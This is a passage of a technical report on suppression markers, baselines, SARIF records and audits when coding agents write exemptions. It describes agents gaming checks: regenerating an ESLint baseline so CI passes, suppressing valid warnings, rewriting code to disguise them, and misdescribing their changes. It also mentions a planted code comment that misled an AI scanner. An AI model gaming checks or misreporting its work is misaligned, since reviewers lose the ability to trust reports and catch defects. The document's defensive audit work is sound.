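week = average((5.0, 4.0))  # type: ignore[arg-type]  # average() only reads it
```

The project also turns on two checks in its configuration file:

```toml
[tool.mypy]
enable_error_code = ["ignore-without-code", "unused-ignore"]
```

These changes affect what mypy reports later:

| Later change | Blanket marker, default settings | New marker and settings |
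|---|---|---|
| Someone misspells `average` on this line | Hidden | Reported |
| Someone fixes the annotation so that it accepts tuples | No report, and the marker stays | `Unused "type: ignore" comment` |
| Someone passes `("5", "4")`, which crashes the program | Hidden | Hidden |

In the last row, the new mistake has the same error code as the old one. The written reason doesn't prevent this, though it may help a reader see that the marker was only about lists and tuples.

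The skipped test in the same example also needs a better marker, because `average` really does mishandle an empty list:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="average([]) returns 0.0")
```

Once someone fixes the function, pytest fails the run and prints `[XPASS(strict)] average([]) returns 0.0`, in the format Ganssle (2022) shows. The developer then knows which marker to delete. With the original skip, pytest would have kept printing `1 passed, 1 skipped`.

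Other tools differ in what they report after a fix:

| Marker left behind | Report by default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript `@ts-ignore` | None | Forbid it with typescript-eslint |
| TypeScript `@ts-expect-error` | Error | Not needed |
| Rust `#[allow]` | None | Turn on Clippy's `allow_attributes` |
| Rust `#[expect]` | Warning: `this lint expectation is unfulfilled` | Turn the warning into an error |
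| ESLint `eslint-disable` | Warning | Set `reportUnusedDisableDirectives` to "error" |
| Ruff `noqa` | None | Select RUF100 |
| Pylint `disable` | None | Turn on `useless-suppression` |
| Go `//nolint` | Reported if golangci-lint runs nolintlint | Not needed |
| Coverage.py `pragma: no cover` | None | Run the separate script |

ESLint used to not report unused markers by default, and its developers proposed changing the default to a warning. ESLint's *Configuration Files* lists a warning as the current default. A warning doesn't change the exit code, so CI can still pass with unused markers, and an agent that checks only whether the command succeeded may never notice them.

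### Baselines that can only shrink

A team that uses a baseline can combine it with a ratchet, a rule that lets the recorded number of violations fall but not rise. In ESLint, the process works like this for a file with ten violations of one rule:

1. The team sets the rule to "error" and runs `eslint --fix --suppress-rule` with the rule's name. ESLint fixes what it can automatically and records the rest. Suppose it can't fix any of them, so the baseline is ten.
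2. A developer adds an eleventh violation. ESLint reports all eleven, and CI fails.
3. The developer removes it and later fixes three old ones, leaving seven. ESLint fails again, because the baseline still allows ten.
4. The developer runs `eslint --prune-suppressions`, which lowers the baseline to seven. From then on, an eighth violation will fail.

The failure in the third step prevents new violations from replacing the ones that were fixed. If ESLint accepted the outdated baseline, someone could add three new violations before CI failed. Rush Stack, which offers another baseline tool for ESLint, tells teams to prune the baseline periodically so that the tool catches new violations in code they have cleaned up.

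Regenerating the baseline defeats the ratchet. Let *b* be the recorded number of violations and *v* the number now in the code. Pruning changes *b* to the smaller of *b* and *v*, so it can never raise the limit. Running `eslint --suppress-all` again sets *b* to *v*, even if *v* has gone up:

| Event | Violations now (*v*) | Baseline if the team only prunes | Baseline if someone regenerates it |
|---|---|---|---|
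| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A developer fixes three | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| An agent adds five | 12 | 7, so CI fails | 12, so CI passes |

An agent told to get ESLint passing can regenerate the baseline with one command. The change appears in a data file that reviewers may not read closely.

A project can prevent this by comparing the baseline in each pull request with the one on the main branch and rejecting any entry that has grown. A person would have to approve legitimate exceptions, such as the first baseline for a new rule. Renaming a source file would also fail the check, since ESLint stores violations under the file's path. The check would need to count inline markers too, because a developer who adds `eslint-disable` comments to three recorded violations can lower the baseline by three without improving the code.

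The agent also needs to see the same results as CI. When ESLint introduced baselines, they worked only from the command line, so an editor that called ESLint directly would still show every old violation. An agent working from the editor's results might start fixing hundreds of old violations during an unrelated task. In version 10.1.0, ESLint (2026) added an `applySuppressions` option for programs that call it directly, but each program has to turn it on.

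### What changes when an agent writes the marker

Writing a reason takes a person a little time and can be embarrassing if the reason is weak, which may lead some people to fix the code instead. In the payoff example from the previous section, an exemption took only 0.01 points of effort, and it would have to take more than 0.40 before fixing the code had the higher payoff. Requiring a sentence of explanation might add noticeable effort for a busy developer, but a language model can write the sentence in the same edit as the marker, so the requirement barely changes its incentives.

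A well-written reason is therefore weaker evidence of effort than it once was. CodeCureAgent explained every verdict, but about a fifth of the suppressions checked were wrong.

Reasons remain useful if they contain something a reviewer can check. thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter*, the guide to a tool designed partly to control agents' suppressions, compares good and bad reasons for silencing a security warning about running shell commands. It gives "Shell is needed" as a bad reason, and as a good one that the command comes from trusted configuration and the program sanitises user input. A reviewer or a second agent can check the good reason by reading the code.

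Specificity, scope and expiry don't lose value in the same way, because the tool checks them regardless of who wrote the marker. Projects that use agents should rely more on these properties and less on required explanations. They can also put the policy in the agent's instructions. *Prefer Expect For Lint Suppressions* does this for Rust, with a one-sentence instruction to use `#[expect]` for suppressions that should disappear once the warning is fixed. It reserves `allow` for broad policies that the team expects to keep. A lint rule then catches the cases where the agent doesn't follow the instruction.

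Agents may also make expiry checks more practical, because they can delete an unused marker as soon as the tool reports it, a dull job that people put off. The error message should name the right repair. When an ESLint baseline is out of date, for example, the message suggests the safe command, `--prune-suppressions`. An agent that saw only "baseline mismatch" might regenerate the file instead.

### What a total ban costs

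The simplest policy is to forbid exemptions, as ESLint's `noInlineConfig` setting does for inline markers. Rust's `forbid` attribute bans exemptions from a particular lint, and trying to override it with `allow` causes a compiler error. ESLint Community's *no-restricted-disable* lets a project ban comments that disable chosen rules, or any rule except those it lists.

A ban on suppression markers can itself have exemptions. The typescript-eslint documentation suggests that projects with awkward types might use ESLint disable comments in specific places rather than turn off the rule against TypeScript markers. An agent could add the same comments whenever the rule blocked it.

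A ban that really holds has a different cost. Linters make mistakes, and golangci-lint's *False Positives* calls them "inevitable". When an agent meets a false positive and can't suppress it, it has to leave the check failing or rewrite correct code. In the Amidst project, where CodeCureAgent suppressed a warning about deliberately swapped arguments, an agent under a ban might have written this:

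```java
var left = version2;
var right = version1;
return compareNewerIsLower(left, right);
```

This should clear the warning, because SonarQube's rule compares the names of arguments and parameters. The program behaves as before, but it has more code and no longer shows that the swap was deliberate, and a reviewer searching for markers would not find the swap.

This kind of rewrite can also hide a real bug. Mypy has an optional check for code that starts a background task and discards the result, which often means the programmer forgot to wait for it. The documentation notes that assigning the result to an otherwise unused variable silences the error:

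```python
_ = asyncio.create_task(f())
```

That is fine if the programmer meant not to wait, but if the missing wait was a mistake, the bug remains and a ban on markers has only made it harder to find.

CodeCureAgent's results give a rough idea of the trade-off. It suppressed 304 of every 1,000 warnings, and about 58 of those suppressions were probably wrong. Banning suppressions would prevent those mistakes, but it would also force the agent to rewrite code or leave a failing check in the other 246 cases. A ban would be worthwhile only if hiding a valid warning did at least four times as much harm as an unnecessary rewrite or failure. That may be true of some rules, but probably not of rules about naming or line length.

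Ruff's new rule categories, still in preview, suggest that a ban on suppression makes most sense for "correctness" rules. Astral advises developers to fix the problems these rules flag rather than suppress them, because the code is wrong as written, but says they should feel comfortable suppressing warnings in less severe categories. Security rules are harder to decide on because a wrong suppression could do serious harm, but Astral says the rules deliberately accept many false positives to miss fewer vulnerabilities. A ban would therefore produce many needless rewrites, some in sensitive code, so it would make more sense to have a person approve each exemption.

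### A list of approved exemptions

The thailint tool's `lazy-ignores` rule requires developers to list the exemptions for each file in a comment at the top:

```python
"""
Suppressions:
    - PLR0912: State machine implementation requires complex branching
"""
```

PLR0912 is a Ruff rule against functions with too many branches. The check has three steps:

1. It searches the file for markers such as `noqa`, `type: ignore`, `nosec` and `eslint-disable`.
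2. It reads the list at the top and matches each entry to markers by rule code.
3. It reports any marker without an entry, and any entry without a marker.

The error message includes an instruction not to add an entry without a human reviewer's explicit permission. But the documented check only compares text, so it can't detect whether anyone gave permission. An agent that can add the marker can also add the entry, and the error message contains a template for the entry.

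One approval can also cover several markers. The tool matches by rule code, so an entry for PLR0912 should satisfy the check for every PLR0912 marker in the file, including one that an agent adds a year later. The guide allows this and gives an example entry that covers all the methods in a module.

The rule also doesn't look for coverage exclusions, xfail markers or changes to linter configuration. It accepts any pytest skip that gives a reason, whatever the reason is, but always reports a JavaScript `it.skip()`. The guide gives two different defaults for the files the rule ignores. The table of options excludes everything under `tests/`, where most skips are, while the description of the configuration class gives an empty list. A project that wants the rule to cover tests should set this option explicitly.

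A list of approved exemptions would work better in a separate file that agents can't change without a designated person's review. Each entry should identify the specific marker and the code it covers, so that approving one exemption doesn't approve later ones. These reviews take time, and reviewers who get dozens of requests a day may approve them without reading them. Requiring review is easier to justify for security rules and skipped tests than for line-length rules.

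### Reporting a problem the agent can't fix

Sometimes an agent knows a warning is correct but can't fix the problem. A total ban on markers then gives it a reason to disguise the problem, while unrestricted use gives it a reason to call the warning a false positive. In several of the experiments on impossible tasks, agents cheated much less when they had a stricter rule and a way to report the problem.

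The thailint guide suggests wording for an agent in this position. The agent names the error and its line, says it has tried several approaches, and asks permission to add a marker with a specific justification. This works if somebody is there to answer. An agent working overnight could instead leave the warning visible, describe its attempts in the pull request, and move on to another task. CI would still fail, and the merge would wait for someone with authority to decide.

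If that person grants an exemption, the marker should show whether the warning was wrong or the problem is still unsolved, because a false positive may call for a change to the rule, while an unsolved problem needs somebody to fix it. A TypeScript project could enforce this distinction with typescript-eslint's description patterns, for example by requiring the description in each `@ts-expect-error` comment to begin with "false positive" or "unresolved". The agent could still choose the wrong label, but a reviewer would know which claim to check.

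## How exemptions should be logged, reviewed and audited

To audit its exemptions, a team needs a record of which warnings each marker hides today, whether an agent wrote it, and whether anyone with authority approved it, because the marker in the code doesn't show these things. The team can get much of this record by running each checking tool twice, once with markers honoured and once with them ignored.

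### What a record should contain

This is a possible record for the type-checker exemption in `prices.py`:

| Field | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden warning | mypy `arg-type`, line 8: a tuple where the function expects a list | The tool, run with markers ignored |
| Marker | `# type: ignore[arg-type]`, covering one line | The source file |
| Author | A coding agent, with its model, its session and the developer who set the task | The agent's session log |
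| Reason | `average()` only reads the values | The author |
| Approver | The developer who owns `prices.py`, with the date | The review system |
| Review date | In six months, or when someone changes `average()` | The project's policy |

The agent should supply only the reason for an exemption, because its description of a change can be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that some agents' descriptions understate the scope of a change or claim changes the agent never made. Only 1.7% of pull requests had serious inconsistencies, but audits are meant to catch rare problems like these.

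The record of each exemption should name a person as well as the agent. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects' policies generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. The record should also include a review date, because a suppressed warning no longer reminds anyone to look at it again.

### How SARIF represents suppressions

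SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, lets different checking tools write their results in the same form. OASIS (2020), a standards consortium, announced in June 2020 that its members had approved version 2.1.0. A SARIF file lists each warning as a result, and a result can carry a list of suppressions:

```json
"suppressions": [{
  "kind": "inSource",
  "status": "underReview",
  "justification": "Input comes from a fixed list"
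}]
```

A suppression object's `kind` is `inSource` for a marker in the code and `external` for an exemption stored elsewhere, such as in a database. Its `status` can be `accepted`, `underReview` or `rejected`. OASIS explains in the standard that these objects help teams show an auditor that they have either fixed each required result or explicitly decided not to.

An empty suppression list means that the tool has suppression information and nobody has suppressed this result. If the list is missing, the information is unavailable. Other programs must treat the result as unsuppressed in both cases, but only the empty list shows an auditor that the tool checked for suppressions.

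The standard has no dedicated fields for the author, the approver or a review date. A tool can store them as custom properties, but other tools won't be set up to read them.

Another problem is that the status field is optional. In a 2019 message about a draft of the standard, Golding made "accepted" the default, but the published text gives no default. A Semgrep file that a user posted to GitHub in 2022 contained a suppression with a kind but no status, and GitHub's code scanning service displayed such results as live warnings. By contrast, Bhat proposed in *Exclude suppressions reported by semgrep in the artifact* that GitLab's scanner leave out any suppressed result unless its status was "underReview" or "rejected". Under that rule, a marker that nobody has reviewed is treated the same as one that a security team has accepted.

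A project can avoid this ambiguity by giving every new suppression the status "underReview" and letting only its approval system change that to "accepted".

### Records inside and outside the source code

An exemption recorded in the source code moves with the code, so the next developer sees it, and version control preserves its history. But anyone who can edit the file can add an exemption, including an agent.

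A record outside the code can have stricter access rules than a comment in the code. In GrammaTech's CodeSonar, a commercial code checker, a developer marks a warning "Deviation Requested", the team approves or rejects the request, and the system records who requested and who approved it. GitLab's *Document nosemgrep comment behavior in SAST* mentions users who want to disable Semgrep's inline comments because the comments let developers bypass findings in the code instead of handling them in the vulnerability management system.

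One weakness of external records is that the system has to recognise the same warning after the code changes. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) describes how this went wrong in deepsec, a security scanner from Vercel. The scanner matched new findings to stored ones by type and title, and the stored status took priority. If a developer fixed a bug and somebody later reintroduced it, deepsec treated the new finding as a duplicate of the fixed one and left it out of the report.

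Rule names can change too. GitLab recommends against naming specific rules in `nosemgrep` comments because it does not guarantee that the names will stay the same. It would be safer to keep the names, since they limit what each marker hides, and have a script update them when they change.

The two kinds of record work best together. Semgrep's commercial platform still records a finding suppressed by a `nosemgrep` comment and sets its status to "Ignored", so a security team can see it without searching the code.

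### The two-run audit

An audit of a pull request compares it with the main branch:

1. Use the same version of the tool for both, with the main branch's configuration. A rule that the pull request turns off will then still run.
2. Run the tool on the main branch with markers honoured, and call the set of reported warnings *V*. Run it again with markers ignored, and call that set *A*.
3. Take the difference, *H* = *A* − *V*. These are the warnings that markers hide.
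4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the pull request to get *H*′.
5. Take *H*′ − *H*, the warnings that are hidden in the pull request but were not hidden before.
6. Send each of these to a reviewer, with the marker, the reason and the surrounding code.

Suppose the audit produces these counts:

| | Main branch | Pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings with markers honoured | 3 | 2 |
| Warnings with markers ignored | 10 | 11 |
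| Hidden warnings | 7 | 9 |

After the change, the ordinary report shows two warnings instead of three, but the code contains 11 instead of 10. An agent fixed one hidden warning, suppressed one that the main branch still reported, and wrote new code with two more hidden warnings. The reviewer therefore receives three entries, one for each newly hidden warning, although the total number of hidden warnings rose by only two.

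One of the three comes from new code in a file that already had a file-wide marker. A search for newly added markers would miss it, but the two-run audit finds it by comparing warnings. The audit does not find markers that hide no warnings, so a project still needs a separate check for those.

Line numbers shift as people edit a file, so the comparison needs a more stable way to identify each warning. SARIF lets tools store a "fingerprint" for this purpose and label each result as new, unchanged, updated or absent compared with an earlier run.

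Many tools support the second run:

| Tool | Option that ignores markers |
|---|---|
| Semgrep | `--disable-nosem` |
| Flake8 | `--disable-noqa` |
| Ruff | `--ignore-noqa` |
| ESLint | `--no-inline-config` |
| Bandit | `--ignore-nosec` |
| pytest, for expected failures | `--runxfail` |

Semgrep applies suppression markers by default, so an auditor has to turn them off to see the findings they hide. A small scanner called securescan can list hidden findings beside the active ones with `--show-suppressed`. Without that option, it leaves them out of its pull request comments, where a reviewer would be most likely to see them.

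Mypy and the TypeScript compiler have no equivalent option, so an auditor has to remove the markers from a temporary copy of the code. For coverage, the tests need to run only once, because Coverage.py records excluded lines anyway and the auditor can produce a second report without the exclusions. Skipped tests need more care, because some require a database or another operating system and will fail without it.

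Neither run covers files that the tool never opens. Semgrep can keep a record of an ignored finding, but it produces no findings for an excluded file. Its default exclusions include folders named `tests`, `test` and `vendors`, and a project can replace the defaults with its own `.semgrepignore` file. Semgrep's documentation warns that developers can then edit that file. An audit should therefore also compare the files scanned and the rules in force before and after each change.

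### AI vulnerability scanners that honour markers

Markers also affect newer security tools that use language models to look for vulnerabilities. Evron examined 12 of these in 2026, reading their source code and running parts of some of them. He helps maintain two of the tools, OpenAnt and raptor, and examined those most closely. Two of the 12 had problems with suppression comments:

| Tool | Treatment of markers | Were hidden findings reported? |
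|---|---|---|
| raptor, Semgrep scan | Overrode them with `--disable-nosem` | Yes, as ordinary findings |
| raptor, optional compiler scan | Honoured them | No |
| Cisco's ai-deep-sast | Honoured `# nosemgrep` | No, and it gave no count |

Cisco's tool flagged the line `return eval(data)` because `eval` runs whatever code it receives. Adding `# nosemgrep` to the end of the line removed the warning, and the report didn't show that a marker had hidden it. Raptor's gap was narrower because its compiler scan was off by default, and Semgrep or another scanner could still find the same problem.

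A report with no findings can mean that the code is safe, that the model missed a vulnerability, or that the tool dropped one before or after the model saw it. The user can't tell which. An attacker who can contribute code could therefore hide a vulnerability with one comment. A coding agent could do the same by accident if its task is to make the security scan pass.

Evron's test for whether a tool discloses a dropped item would also suit an exemption log. The output that users receive must either name the item or include it in a count of skipped items. A message that appears only in the console doesn't count, because someone reading the report won't see it.

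The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. Evron told each tool's maintainers before publication, and many of the problems, including those in raptor, have since been fixed. The paper does not mention a fix for Cisco's tool.

Overriding every marker brings back all the false positives that people have already dismissed. A scanner could avoid this by ignoring the markers during the scan and then listing the suppressed findings separately.

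When an AI model reviews exemptions, the written reasons can also mislead it. In one of Evron's three trials, the scanner RepoAudit dismissed a real vulnerability because of a planted comment describing the code as safe. The evidence is mixed, though, and Evron cites a study of eight models in which such comments had no significant overall effect. OpenAI's Codex Security has a sensible rule to dismiss findings only on evidence from the code. An AI reviewer could likewise check the reason for a marker against the code.

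### The MISRA deviation process

Carmakers and other manufacturers of safety-critical products have long had a formal procedure for exemptions. MISRA publishes rules for writing C and C++ in such products, and calls an approved violation a deviation. The guidance from MISRA (2021) divides its guidelines into three categories:

- Nobody may violate a mandatory guideline.
- A developer may violate a required guideline only with an approved deviation.
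- A developer may violate an advisory guideline without a deviation, but the project must still identify the violation.

A project can make a guideline stricter but can't relax a mandatory or required one. It may drop an advisory guideline if it documents why.

A deviation record includes the guideline that the code violates, the location, the circumstances, the reason and any precautions. The developer's convenience is not an acceptable reason, and a deviation is not allowed if a reasonable alternative would avoid the violation. A designated technical authority must consent to every deviation. False positives are handled separately. Someone explains why the tool is wrong and, if possible, gets the toolmaker to agree. A qualified person must approve the explanation.

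MISRA's example deviation record concerns vehicle software. A rule required the programmers to convert two numbers to a larger type before multiplying them, but their compiler then produced code that was up to 100 times slower, which put the vehicle's emissions target at risk. The record gives the team's reasons for rejecting four alternatives, including a faster clock and a different processor. A team leader raised the deviation on 14 March 2015, and an engineering director approved it on 12 April.

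The record, D_00102, lists ten tags for places in the code. But the comment in the example code refers to R_00102, probably a typo, so anyone who searched for that identifier would not find the record. A short script could catch such broken links by checking that every marker points to an existing record.

Because many deviations follow familiar patterns, MISRA also has deviation permits. A permit describes a situation in which a violation may be justified and the conditions the code must meet. Programmers still need a deviation record, but the permit supplies much of its text and makes it easier to review. The example permit for the multiplication problem has five conditions. A tool could check four of them, including those on the sizes of the numbers and the presence of exactly two operands. The fifth is that the programmer intended the calculation to use the larger type, and a tool can't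 establish that from the code.

Permits seem well suited to coding agents. A team could approve common exemptions in advance, such as one for an unused argument that a library requires, and let agents apply them whenever a tool confirms that the conditions are met. An agent would have to request approval for anything else. This would leave people more time for unusual cases.

MISRA acknowledges that the full process of compiling and reviewing deviations can take substantial effort from experienced staff. In Electronic Design's *The Human Side of MISRA C Compliance*, one consultancy, ByteSnap Design, estimates that compliance adds 10% to 15% to development time for new code and 30% to 35% for existing code. These estimates cover all compliance work, including fixing violations. The full process may be reasonable for a car's control software, but it would be excessive for exemptions from a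 naming rule in a web application. Even MISRA doesn't require a deviation record for every violation of an advisory guideline.

### Do reviewers notice markers?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often reviewers notice a suppression, skip or coverage exclusion. Indirect evidence suggests a project shouldn't rely on ordinary code review to catch them.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that the people who do get involved are often steering the agent rather than independently checking its code.

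When reviewers do comment, they mostly write about things other than markers. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) classified about 19,000 review comments on agents' pull requests. Style accounted for about 10%, testing for just over 5% and security for about 3%. Comments on markers could fall into any of these groups, and the data can't show what reviewers overlooked.

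AI reviewers may notice more markers, but people may not act on their comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Of the conversations that an AI reviewer started, 85% to 87% ended after its first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions were probably bad, so the low rate does not mean that developers ignored good advice. But if an AI reviewer objects to a marker only in a comment, the marker can still easily be merged.

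Approval requests have a similar problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The sample was not representative of developers, but the result suggests that a request for approval doesn't guarantee careful thought.

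A team could measure how much protection review provides by planting unjustified markers in some test pull requests and recording the share that reviewers catch. It would tell reviewers beforehand that it will do this from time to time, and it would have to keep the planted markers out of the finished product.

### How many exemptions to check

A project with thousands of existing exemptions can't review them all at once, but it can check a random sample. If a share *p* of them are unjustified, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

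1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of exemptions are unjustified, a reviewer who checks 59 at random has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95.2% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer finds none, the true share is probably below about 5%. At a 5% share, the sample would contain about three unjustified exemptions on average, too few to estimate the share precisely.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every unjustified exemption. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, *p* is effectively halved and the sample has to be about twice as large:

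| Share unjustified | Checks needed if the reviewer recognises all | Checks needed if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 15 | 31 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These figures give a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a very large collection. The first row uses the error rate from CodeCureAgent's suppressions. At that rate, even a small audit would probably reveal the problem.

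The last row shows why random sampling is poor at finding rare, serious cases. Suppose one of a project's 1,000 exemptions hides a vulnerability that would let an attacker take over the system. A random sample of 59 has only a 5.9% chance of including it, however carefully the reviewer works.

The reviewer can do much better by choosing some exemptions according to risk. If 40 of the 1,000 exemptions concern security, the reviewer can check all 40 and pick the other 19 at random. That is still 59 checks, but they are certain to include the dangerous exemption if it is one of the 40. The reviewer should also check other risky exemptions every time, such as new file-wide markers and skips of tests that passed before the change. The random checks are still necessary because a marker that looks harmless can conceal a serious problem.

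Markers added by a single command should usually count as one decision. If a bulk tool added 500 identical comments, checking 59 of them would reveal little about the project's other exemptions.

### Measures and how to game them

Several simple measures can show a team where to look, but each can improve without the code getting any better:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can improve misleadingly |
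|---|---|---|
| New exemptions per 1,000 changed lines | A sudden increase in use | Someone uses one broad marker instead of several narrow ones, or pads the change with extra lines |
| Share of markers that are useless | Neglected clean-up | Someone adds markers that hide real warnings |
| Survival time | Exemptions that nobody revisits | Someone deletes old markers and adds them again |
| Share of warnings suppressed instead of fixed | A preference for suppression | Someone creates trivial warnings and fixes them |

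For example, six new markers in 3,000 changed lines is a rate of 2 per 1,000. Replacing them with one file-wide marker cuts the rate to 0.33 per 1,000, even though that marker hides at least as many warnings. The number of newly hidden warnings, which the two-run audit provides, is a better measure because it doesn't fall when a broad marker replaces several narrow ones.

The share of useless markers can mislead in a similar way. If 50 of a project's 100 markers are useless, adding 100 that hide real warnings reduces the share from 50% to 25%. Survival times must also account for markers still in the code when the measurement ends.

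All these measures are more informative when a team compares agents with people in the same repository. They work better for finding exemptions to examine than as targets. If training rewarded an agent for a low exemption rate, the agent could learn to use broader markers or edit the configuration instead. It is harder to game the share of randomly sampled exemptions that an independent reviewer judges unjustified, though this measure depends on the reviewer having enough time and knowledge.

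### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

An audit offers little protection if the agent can change it. The agent must be able to edit code and propose exemptions, but it has no need to approve them. Approval should require an account that the agent can't use, and another agent should not count as an approver unless someone with authority has allowed it.

CI should load the checker's configuration, the baseline, the list of approved exemptions and the audit script from a protected branch or a separate repository. If it loads them from the pull request, the agent can change the rules and the code they apply to in the same edit. Some tools also allow central control. Semgrep's platform, for example, has an organisation-wide setting for inline comments (still in beta) and can store excluded paths outside the repository.

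The audit job should write the exemption log using its own account, and agents should not be able to edit or delete entries. The agent's session log needs the same protection, because some actions leave no trace in the finished code. For instance, an agent might try twice to fix a correct security warning and then call the warning a false positive.

An approval should apply only to the code and marker that the approver saw. Suppose a developer approves a `# nosec` comment on a command that uses fixed text, and an agent later changes the line to use text from a website visitor. The marker still suppresses the same rule, although the command is now much riskier. If the approval system stores a fingerprint of the approved code, it can detect the change and send the line back for approval.
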